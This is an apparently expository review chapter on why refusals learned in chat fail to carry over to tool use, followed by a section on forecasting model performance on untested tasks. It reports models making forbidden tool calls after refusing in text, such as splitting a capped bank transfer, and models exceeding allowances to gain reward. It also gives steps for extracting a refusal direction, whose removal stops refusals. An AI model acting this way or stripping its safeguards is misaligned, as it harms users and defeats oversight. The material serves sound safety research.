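Across five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 10 per cent in Command-R-7B to 52 per cent in Qwen3-14B, although these two models had refused similar shares of harmful requests in chat (67 and 75 per cent). Under pressure, Qwen's gap rose to 66 per cent. Command-R's small gap offers limited reassurance, because the model called a tool for only 11 per cent of harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe. Safety reminders in the system prompt reduced the gap from 25 to 3 per cent in Gemma-3-27B, but only from 63 to 39 per cent in Qwen.

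The versions with tools were also worded differently and named particular tools, so the wording could explain some of the gap. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, kept the prompts identical. They simulated a bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting larger sums. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never suggested breaking the rules, but with them it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 12 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on how the request was framed. In one example, a model refused in chat to transfer $2,000, but with tools it sent $1,000 twice. According to the abstract, both models tested complied perfectly in text, but in the results Mistral 7B gave rule-breaking advice in up to 18 per cent of cases.

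Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, added the parts of a tool-use prompt one at a time in eight open models. Telling a model that it was an agent hardly affected refusals. Listing the tools reduced refusals in all eight models, even when the model was told to reply conversationally, and telling it to make a call reduced them further. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals fell from 94 to 40 per cent when the prompt listed the tools, and to 10 per cent when the model was also told to make a call. The total drop ranged from 16 to 84 percentage points across the models.

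Larger commercial models have the problem too. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found that all six sometimes refused in words but made a forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even with a system prompt that stressed safety. They classified the text by the model's last reply, after all the calls, so in some of these cases the model may have retrieved private data and then declined to reveal it.

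### How to extract a refusal direction

To find out what changes inside the model, researchers use a method from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Like the simpler method for finding a truth direction, it subtracts one average activation from another:

1. Run the model on harmful and harmless requests, and record the activation at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer starts.
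2. At each layer, subtract the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones and scale the result to length 1:

   *r* = (mean *h* for harmful − mean *h* for harmless) / ‖mean *h* for harmful − mean *h* for harmless‖.

3. Choose a layer. Gupta and colleagues took the one with the largest difference between the averages, within a band from 35 to 85 per cent of the way up.

The dot product *s* = *h*·*r* then measures the signal's strength for a new request. When Arditi and colleagues removed this direction from every layer and token, chat models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

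The requests in this comparison differ in harmfulness, so the direction may represent harm rather than the decision to refuse. An alternative is to compute the direction from harmful requests only, by comparing those the model refused with those it answered. Gupta and colleagues found cosines of 0.69 to 0.86 between the two directions, so they are closely related but not identical. *Minionese* (2026) cites evidence that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, and that a model can still represent a request as harmful after someone has tricked it into complying.

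### Absent, weak or disconnected

There are three possible explanations for the missing refusals. A model with tools could lack the internal signal that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The signal could be present but weak, as the task signal sometimes is when a model fails at an ordinary task. Or it could be present but have less influence on a tool call than on a written reply.

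Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, tested whether the signal persists in agent format. They took 400 harmful requests and changed each as little as possible to make a harmless counterpart. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 per cent of the harmful requests in chat and 3 per cent of the same requests in agent format.

The refusal direction from chat separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.927 in chat and 0.740 in agent format. A direction computed from agent prompts reached 0.834 on new agent prompts. Harmful and harmless requests were therefore still separable in agent format, but less clearly and along a somewhat different direction. Rodríguez and colleagues likewise found that harmfulness remained easy to read from the activations when their models had tools, so a missing signal does not explain the failed refusals in these models.

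Pan and colleagues then looked for the part of the agent prompt that weakened the signal. The table shows the AUROC of the chat direction as they changed the prompt.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Agent role and instructions, no tools listed | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tools listed in a schema | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| The same tools in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
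| Schema filled with meaningless words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The format of the tool list mattered much more than its content. Listing the tools in plain text restored most of the refusals lost with the schema, while a schema full of meaningless words reduced refusals nearly as much as a real one. Lengthening a chat prompt to match the tool prompt had little effect. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use has taught models to associate schemas with taking action. Something similar may happen without tools, since *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports weaker refusals when a model has to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter.

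To test whether the format affects behaviour through the activations, the researchers computed the average change that a schema causes in Llama's activations on harmful requests. They subtracted this change while the model answered agent prompts. At a moderate strength, refusals rose from 5 to 47.5 per cent and harmful calls fell from 95 to 45 per cent. At twice that strength, 77.5 per cent of outputs were unusable. Subtracting a random direction would be a useful control, but it is unlikely to produce proper refusals, so the schema probably does suppress refusals.

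One remedy is to have the model first judge the request with the tools described in plain text, and to show it the schema only if it considers the request safe. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 23.8 to 70.6 per cent. Keeping the schema during the judgement raised it to 45.0 per cent. The advantage of plain text came mostly from two small open models, and GPT-5.4-mini refused more often when it judged with the schema (66.4 per cent) than with plain text (57.4 per cent).

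### What happens when researchers restore the signal

If a weak signal were the whole explanation, restoring it to its strength in chat should bring the refusals back. Gupta and colleagues tried this with activation patching. They changed the activation on the prompt with tools to

*h*′ = *h* + (*s*(chat) − *s*(tools)) *r*,

which changes its position along *r* and nothing else.

| Model | Chat refusals before and after removing *r* | Signal with tools | Unsafe calls reversed by restoring it |
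|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 78% → 94% | Weaker | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% → 33% | Weaker | 20% |
| Command-R-7B | 68% → 33% | Weaker | 34% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 66% → 100% | Weaker | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71% → 59% | About the same | 13% |

The signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. But restoring it reversed only a minority of unsafe calls in every model except Gemma. In most reversals, the model made no call. It replaced the unsafe call with a safe one in only 3 to 9 per cent of cases. Strengthening the signal enough to eliminate nearly all unsafe calls also garbled the output or eliminated most of the harmless calls. The signal therefore seems to have more influence on whether a model makes a call than on whether that call is safe.

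Removing a refusal direction should reduce refusals, but the second column shows that it increased them in Qwen and Gemma, so the direction may not control refusal in those models. For Gemma, the researchers had to adjust the direction first because removing the original one made the output degenerate. Command-R is the clearest case because removing the direction halved its refusals with little side effect on harmless prompts, and its signal was weaker with tools. Even so, restoring the signal reversed only a third of its unsafe calls, though there were only about 36 such calls.

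The remaining calls could occur because the signal is disconnected, or because parts of the signal outside *r* are weak. The second explanation is plausible because refusal probably involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal, and Gupta and colleagues restored only one direction at one layer.

Rodríguez and colleagues provide better evidence of disconnection. They compared chat and tool prompts with equally strong harm signals and found that models with tools started refusing only at a much higher level of harm, so a difference in signal strength can't explain the result. They also identified neurons that contributed more to the harm signal in one setting than in the other. In seven models, switching off one setting's neurons weakened its harm signal more than switching off the other setting's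 neurons or a matched random set did. The harm signal therefore depends on partly different neurons in the two settings, although this experiment didn't measure refusals.

Together, the interventions suggest that the signal is present but weakened, and that restoring it does so little probably because it is poorly connected to the action. How much each problem contributes varies between models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the measured signal did not weaken, so weakness along that direction can't explain the model's gap between chat and tool use. The patching result for this model is less certain because its rate of unsafe calls was 61 per cent in that experiment and 29 per cent in the main one.

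A model can therefore represent harm similarly in two settings and still behave differently in them. The persona subspaces behind emergent misalignment carried a disposition across domains, but the model was writing text in all of those tests. When a model uses tools, it also has to turn its assessment of a request into a different kind of output.

### Is safety harder to generalise than skill?

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that part of the difficulty lies in safety itself, although better training might close the gap. When a task changes slightly, the best safe way to do it can change much more than the best way that ignores safety. Suppose a drone has to fly to a target, and the target moves a little so that a forbidden zone now lies in between. The direct route hardly changes, but the safe route now has to go around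 the zone. An agent trained on only some tasks has to infer what to do in the rest, which is harder when the right behaviour changes abruptly.

The paper proves a version of this for a simple control problem. A system's state depends on its previous state, the agent's action and outside disturbances. The task *Q* specifies which deviations from zero are costly, and *K*(*Q*) is the rule that turns states into actions. The unsafe rule is the best one for random disturbances that average out to zero, while the safe rule is the best one for the worst possible disturbances. The Lipschitz constant measures how abruptly the rule can change with the task:

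Lip(*K*) = largest value of ‖*K*(*Q*₁) − *K*(*Q*₂)‖ / ‖*Q*₁ − *Q*₂‖.

In one dimension, if actions have unit effect and unit cost, the theorem reduces to

Lip(*K* safe) ≥ Lip(*K* unsafe) / (6*a*),

where *a* is the fraction of the current state that persists to the next step. With *a* = 0.05, the safe rule can change at least 3.3 times as abruptly as the unsafe one. With *a* = 0.2, the factor is 0.83, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any difference. In simulations, however, the safe rule consistently had the larger constant, even where the theorem's conditions did not hold.

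The researchers then trained agents to imitate a safe or an unsafe teacher in three settings. The first was the control problem itself. In the second, a simulated quadcopter had to reach a target. One safe teacher avoided forbidden regions, and another prepared for the worst possible disturbing force. In the third, Llama-3.2-1B learned to use customer management software by imitating GPT-5.2 with or without safety rules, such as warning the user about an invalid email address. The table shows how much each agent's actions differed from its teacher's, using a different error scale for each setting.

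| Setting | Teacher | Error on trained tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden regions | 0.6 | 145 |
| | Safe, resists disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer management | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

In every setting, the agents copied both kinds of teacher about equally well on the trained tasks but copied the safe ones much less well on new tasks. The effect was much smaller for the language model, which was tiny by current standards. The proof doesn't cover language models, and the experiments cover only imitation, not training by reward. The theory concerns new tasks, whereas the chat experiments keep the request and change only how the model responds. The theory could still help explain the gap between chat and tool use, because a refusal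 in chat is much the same for every request, while acting safely with tools depends on the details of each task.

### Where safety training did transfer

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained Qwen3.5-4B by reward instead of imitation and found considerable transfer. The training tasks required the model to allocate resources or complete computing jobs within a stated allowance, but it could earn more reward by exceeding the allowance. One version received only the reward for the work, while another also lost a point if it broke a rule at any stage. The first four rows of the table show how these two versions and the original model handled new situations. The last row comes from separate versions trained on repairing and certifying software. A profitable violation earns more reward than any permitted strategy could.

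| New situation | Measure | Original | Work reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other allowances and wordings | Profitable violations | 3% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Separate limit for each account | Profitable violations | 16% | 78% | 3% |
| Rules on evidence change during the task | Safe completions | 67% | 53% | 89% |
| Changing evidence and permissions combined | Safe completions | 42% | 45% | 56% |
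| Software repair to resource allocation | All violations | 63% | 74% | 63% |

The penalty's effect carried over to new wordings and to a new scope of permission, in which each account had its own limit. The model still used larger allowances almost every time it received them, so it had not simply become reluctant to use resources.

Transfer was weaker when several changing rules applied at once. With the penalty, the model completed only 36 of 64 such tasks safely. Transfer largely disappeared when the kind of work changed. The model trained on software repair with the penalty broke no rules in 48 attempts at that work, but on resource allocation it broke them in 39 of 62 attempts, as often as the original model. It committed slightly fewer profitable violations than the original, 17 against 20. The penalty thus prevented the increase in violations that came with training on the work reward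 alone, but it did not make the model much safer than the original.

These results suggest that penalising an agent's own unsafe actions can protect against similar violations elsewhere, at least in one small model with clearly stated rules. All of the tasks involved tools, so the results don't show that refusals learned in chat would carry over to actions.

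## Predicting performance on tasks not yet tested

Developers can't test every task a model will meet, so they rely on what it learns on some tasks carrying over to others. Instruction tuning began as a test of whether this happens. In 2021 researchers at Google tuned FLAN, a model with 137 billion weights, on the clusters of datasets that Zhao and colleagues later used for Llama 2. To test it on one type of task, such as translation, they left that type's cluster out of the tuning. On held-out tasks FLAN did substantially better than the same model without tuning. It also beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in the prompt.

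Gains were large for translation, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another, but small for tasks that already amount to finishing a sentence, where an instruction adds little. Models with eight billion weights or fewer got worse at held-out tasks. But small models can gain, as Llama 2 7B did on MMLU, although the map of its layers did not extend to held-out tasks. Tuning seems to help most when the base model already has an ability that a bare prompt fails to bring out. This is a rough guide to which tasks should gain, but it doesn't predict a model's score on a new one.

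Researchers can try to forecast the average score of many models, the score of one model, or a disposition such as honesty or refusal. They have had the most success with averages and the least with dispositions.

### Learning curves from function vectors

If two tasks share machinery, a model might learn them at about the same time. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested this in nine base models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They then tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task develops during pretraining without using any of its scores:

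1. For every task, give the model prompts with examples and keep those it answers correctly. Average the activations at the last token to get a vector *v*, and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute the similarity of each pair of tasks, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls as the distance between them grows:

   *K*(*i*, *j*) = exp(−‖*v*(*i*) − *v*(*j*)‖² / 2σ²).

3. Set one composite task *c* aside. For each checkpoint *t*, list the accuracies *y*(*t*) on all the other tasks and compute one weight per task:

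   α(*t*) = (*K* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *y*(*t*),

   where *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a small number that prevents extreme weights.
4. Predict the accuracy on *c* at that checkpoint as the sum, over the other tasks, of *K*(*c*, *i*) · α(*i*, *t*).
5. Repeat this for every checkpoint to get a whole curve.

Suppose there are only two known tasks, which are very different from each other, and the new task has a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second. If accuracy at some checkpoint is 80 per cent on the first and 20 per cent on the second, the predicted accuracy on the new task is about 0.9 · 80 + 0.1 · 20 = 74 per cent. Step 3 also corrects for similarity among the known tasks, so that five near-copies of one task don't count five times.

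The table gives the results for four of the nine models, averaged over 26 composite tasks. Errors are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Model | *R*², all other tasks | Error | *R*², simple tasks only | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.68 | 19.5 | 0.72 | 30.1 |
| Crystal 7B | 0.68 | 13.3 | 0.57 | 31.5 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.77 | 6.8 | 0.69 | 20.8 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.84 | 9.9 | 0.86 | 24.2 |

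The *R*² values are less impressive than they look because they are squared correlations between the predicted and actual curves. A prediction that was 20 points too high throughout would still score 1. In OLMo-2 13B, *R*² rose slightly when the researchers used only simple tasks, even though the error more than doubled. Most accuracy curves also rise during training, so almost any rising curve will correlate with them. The average curve of the other composite tasks would therefore be a good baseline.

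The good predictions come from having close relatives of the target task in the full set. For translating French into upper-case English, for example, the set includes translating French into lower-case English and Spanish into upper-case English. In OLMo-2 7B, *R*² was 0.99 for this task but only 0.51 for translating English into upper-case French. With simple tasks alone, the error rose by 13.5 points on average over the nine models, so results on the parts of a task are much less useful for prediction than results on other tasks that combine similar parts.

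The method can't be used to predict that a model will fail at a task, because a task has a vector only if the model answers some examples correctly. The researchers also discarded tasks on which accuracy hardly changed during training, mostly ones that involve spelling a word backwards. For eight of the nine models, they used the whole activation rather than the output of selected attention heads. Some of the similarity may therefore reflect the form of the answer, such as capital letters, as Opiełka and colleagues found for function vectors. The study covers only pretraining, so it doesn't show whether the same vectors would predict what instruction tuning improves.

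Researchers can also use other models' results to forecast the order in which a model will learn tasks. Liu and colleagues ranked tasks by when each model first reached 80 per cent accuracy, and the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.81. It fell to about 0.5 when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score. Models usually learned composite tasks after their components, but in 22 of 76 cases the composite came before at least one component, so a model that fails on a component may still succeed on the composite task.

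### An average over many models

Forecasts work best when only one feature of the task changes. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, translated 100 templates for school maths problems into 15 languages and filled each template with 20 sets of names and numbers. Because the underlying problems are the same in every language, differences in difficulty must come from the language or the translation. They tested open instruction-tuned models and fitted

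log-odds of a correct answer = effects of model and language features + effects of the family, model and template + *u*(language) + *u*(model, language).

The features include the model's size, whether it reasons before answering, how many web pages exist in the language, and how much the language's grammar differs from English. The *u* terms account for what the features can't explain. One is for a language that is unexpectedly hard for all models, and the other is for a model that is unexpectedly good or bad in one language.

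To forecast performance in a language, the researchers fitted the equation to the other 14 languages and set both *u* terms to zero. The error averaged 3.2 percentage points for predictions of the mean over all models and was 5.98 points for predictions of a single model in a single language. Judging by the improvements the paper reports, using the average over the other languages as the forecast would have given errors of roughly 8.6 and 9.8 points.

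The features explained 92 per cent of the variation between languages but only 23 per cent of the variation specific to a model in a language. They are therefore little help in predicting whether a particular model will do worse in Estonian than its general ability suggests. Predicted and actual scores for single models had a correlation of 0.96, but most of that correlation comes from the difference between weak and strong models, which is already clear from their scores in the other 14 languages.

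Averages are easier to predict because the peculiarities of single models largely cancel out. In the fitted equation, *u*(model, language) has a standard deviation of 0.578. For a model that would otherwise get half the problems right, a shift of that size changes the score by 14 points. The study counted 46 models, with some appearing once with reasoning and once without. If their deviations were independent, the deviation of their average would be

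0.578 / √46 ≈ 0.085,

or about 2 points. Models from one developer probably share some weaknesses, so the real cancellation is less complete.

The equation predicted that Apertus-70B would score 75 per cent in English, but the model scored 23. This 52-point error shifts the average across 46 models by only 1.1 points, though it would matter a great deal to anyone who had chosen Apertus-70B.

This is also a favourable case for forecasting, because school maths needs much the same reasoning in every language. A similar forecast for questions about local history would probably be worse, because models often learn facts separately in each language.

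### What a model's other scores reveal

A model's scores on existing tests might predict its score on a new one if all the scores depend on a few general abilities. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks, such as recalling digits, naming a colour while ignoring a conflicting word, and working out what a character in a story believes. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for the most variation between models.

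The scores shared two dimensions. The main one accounted for 39 per cent of the variation and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. The other accounted for about 17 per cent, going by the paper's figures, but it changed considerably with the model families sampled and did not reliably improve predictions. More than 40 per cent of the variation lies outside both. Measurement noise can't explain most of that, because scores on all but one of the tasks were highly reliable. A general factor can therefore predict that a large model will probably beat a small one, but it leaves out much of what distinguishes the tasks a given model does well from those it does badly.

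Grouping tasks by the ability they measure in people did little to improve predictions of language models' scores. The researchers used five groups, such as working memory and cognitive control, and predicted the scores of model families left out of the fitting. Adding a model's scores on other tasks from the same group reduced the error by 3 per cent, and about 15 per cent of all possible groupings did at least as well. In a simulation with groups about as distinct as in human data, random groupings rarely did as well as the real one, so the test could probably have detected grouping of that strength. Scores on two working-memory tasks, recalling digits and spotting when a letter repeats an earlier one, had a correlation of 0.32 in people and 0.08 in the models. The fact that two tasks measure the same ability in people is therefore weak evidence that they depend on the same ability in a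 language model.

The subject matter of a task is also an unreliable guide to how well a model will perform. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) tested four models on predicting one column of a table from the others, such as whether a person has diabetes from the rest of a health survey. The 316 tasks covered several columns in each of 31 datasets. For GPT-4o-mini, the dataset explained only 19 per cent of the variation in AUROC between tasks. Within one dataset, the model could do very well on some columns and worse than chance on others.

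Part of this variation arises because some columns are hard to predict by any method. When the researchers divided each AUROC by that of a conventional model trained on labelled data, the dataset explained 53 per cent of the variation in the resulting ratios. So GPT-4o-mini does better on some subjects than others, but knowing this doesn't much help a user who needs a usable prediction for one particular column.

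Across the 31 main tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC explained about half of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's. Someone choosing a new model may therefore learn more from how other models did on the same task than from how the new model did on related ones.

### Forecasts without any scores

A new benchmark may have no results from other models to consult. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gave GPT-5 written descriptions of benchmarks, without their names or any results, and asked it to predict the scores that papers had reported for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On 1,523 results published in 2025, GPT-5's predictions were wrong by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for always predicting the overall mean. In a small trial, seven doctoral students made 140 predictions from the same descriptions and were wrong by 19.6 points on average. GPT-5 had a smaller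 error on the same items.

Predictions that are off by 15 points are too inaccurate for deciding whether to deploy a model, but they may be accurate enough for choosing which benchmark to build. GPT-5 was better at ranking. When two parts of a benchmark differed only in content, it usually predicted correctly which would be harder, especially when the real difference was large.

The researchers examined the 100 largest errors in predicted accuracy. In 34 per cent of them, GPT-5 relied too much on the score that guessing would produce. In 32 per cent, it underestimated how errors accumulate over several steps. For example, a model that gets each of ten steps right 95 per cent of the time completes all ten 60 per cent of the time. In another 22 per cent, its predictions treated a model's general abilities as carrying over equally well to every task, an assumption that partial sharing undermines.

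A user who has the inputs for a new task but no correct answers can predict performance better by running the model and examining its output. Ren and colleagues found that the spread of the model's predicted probabilities was the most useful signal. Across the 31 main tasks, the standard deviation of these probabilities explained 61 per cent of the variation in AUROC for GPT-4o and 27 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. If a model gives every patient a risk of about 30 per cent, it can't distinguish the sick from the healthy. But a wide spread doesn't guarantee success, because a model can be confidently wrong. Asking the models to predict their own performance before they were given any data worked to some extent for GPT-4o and hardly at all for the smaller models. All four models are now old, and newer ones may predict their own performance better.

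### Honesty and refusal

There is much less evidence that anyone can predict a disposition in an untested setting. The closest thing to a direct test is the 63 safety-benchmark results in Park and colleagues' data. GPT-5's average error on these was 15.8 points, about the same as on the rest of the data. That suggests safety scores are not unusually hard to guess, but the descriptions covered existing tests, and only for two models. The results don't show that a forecaster could predict behaviour in a situation that no benchmark designer had thought of.

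Ability is a poor guide to whether a model reports its own uncertainty honestly. Hou and colleagues asked 54 models to classify strings of letters and to place a high or low bet on each answer. Of these, 37 always made the same bet, including Gemma 3 27B, which always bet low even though it was right 86.7 per cent of the time. For many models, the bets mostly reflected a preference for a label rather than an attitude to risk. When the researchers reran 51 of the models with the letters A and B for the two bets and swapped the letters' meanings, 30 chose the same letter at least 90 per cent of the time.

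Tests in one setting can also rank models incorrectly for another. Qwen3-14B refused slightly more harmful requests in chat than Command-R-7B, but was five times as likely to act on the refused requests when it had tools. Measurements inside the model don't yet solve this problem. The Mahalanobis cosine predicts how well a truth probe will transfer, but only with labelled examples from the new task. Predicting misalignment from earlier activations requires scores from after the harmful training.

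Average performance is often the wrong thing to predict, even if the prediction is reliable. A developer who wants to know whether a model lies or obeys a dangerous request usually cares about the setting where it behaves worst, and rare failures have little effect on an average.

### Choosing what to test

When tasks share only part of what they need, the value of testing one task as a stand-in for another depends on how alike scores are within a group. Let ρ be the share of the variation in scores that comes from the group a task belongs to. If the tasks within each group are otherwise interchangeable, testing *k* of them explains

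*k*ρ² / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

of the variation in the scores of the group's untested tasks. The table uses the two values that Ren and colleagues found for GPT-4o-mini, 0.19 for the plain AUROC and 0.53 for the adjusted one, and an invented value for a close-knit group.

| ρ | 1 task tested | 2 tasks | 10 tasks | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 4% | 6% | 13% | 19% |
| 0.53 | 28% | 37% | 49% | 53% |
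| 0.90 | 81% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

Results from other tasks in the group can explain at most a fraction ρ of the variance in performance on an untested task. When ρ is low, the only reliable way to find out how well a model performs on a task is to test it on that task.

In an invented example, a developer plans to use a model for 40 tasks but can test only ten. The developer has sorted the tasks into five groups of eight, and scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points. If ρ is 0.90, testing two tasks per group reduces the uncertainty about each untested task's score to about 6 points. If ρ is 0.19, the uncertainty is still 14.5 points, so the ten tests barely help predict the other 30 scores. In that case, the developer should test the ten tasks where failure would do the most harm and treat performance on the rest as unknown.

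The procedure for abilities is as follows:

1. Group the tasks by what the evidence suggests they share, such as the operation, the answer format, the language and whether the model uses tools. Human labels such as "working memory" are not enough.
2. Estimate ρ from similar models that already have scores on many of the tasks. If there are none, test at least two tasks in each group and see how far apart the scores are.
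3. Where ρ is high, spread the tests across the groups. Where it is low, test the most important tasks directly.
4. Within each task, use many different problems instead of many versions of a few.

Enevoldsen and colleagues found that their forecast got worse when they added results from only one or two maths templates in the new language. With one template, the error for a single model rose from 5.98 to 8.38 points, even though the template came in 20 versions. With five templates, the error was 5.63, slightly lower than with none, and it fell to 4.19 with ten and 2.73 with 20.

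A very small test does harm only if it gets too much weight. If *F* is the standard error of the forecast and *T* that of the test, the best weight for the test is

*F*² / (*F*² + *T*²).

If errors follow a bell curve, the forecast for one model has a standard error of about 7.5 points, and a test with ten templates has a standard error of 7.3 points. The two should therefore get roughly equal weight. Combining them should give an average error of about 4.2 points, which agrees with the measured value. A test with a single template has a standard error of about 23 points, so it should get a weight of only 10 per cent.

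Developers should test dispositions separately in each setting, including chat, tool use, every language in use and prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, rather than estimate them from results in similar settings. Each setting also needs enough prompts to reveal rare failures. If a model fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of passing 300 tests is about 5 per cent. So 300 passes are good evidence that the model fails on less than 1 per cent of prompts, but only for prompts drawn from the same setting.
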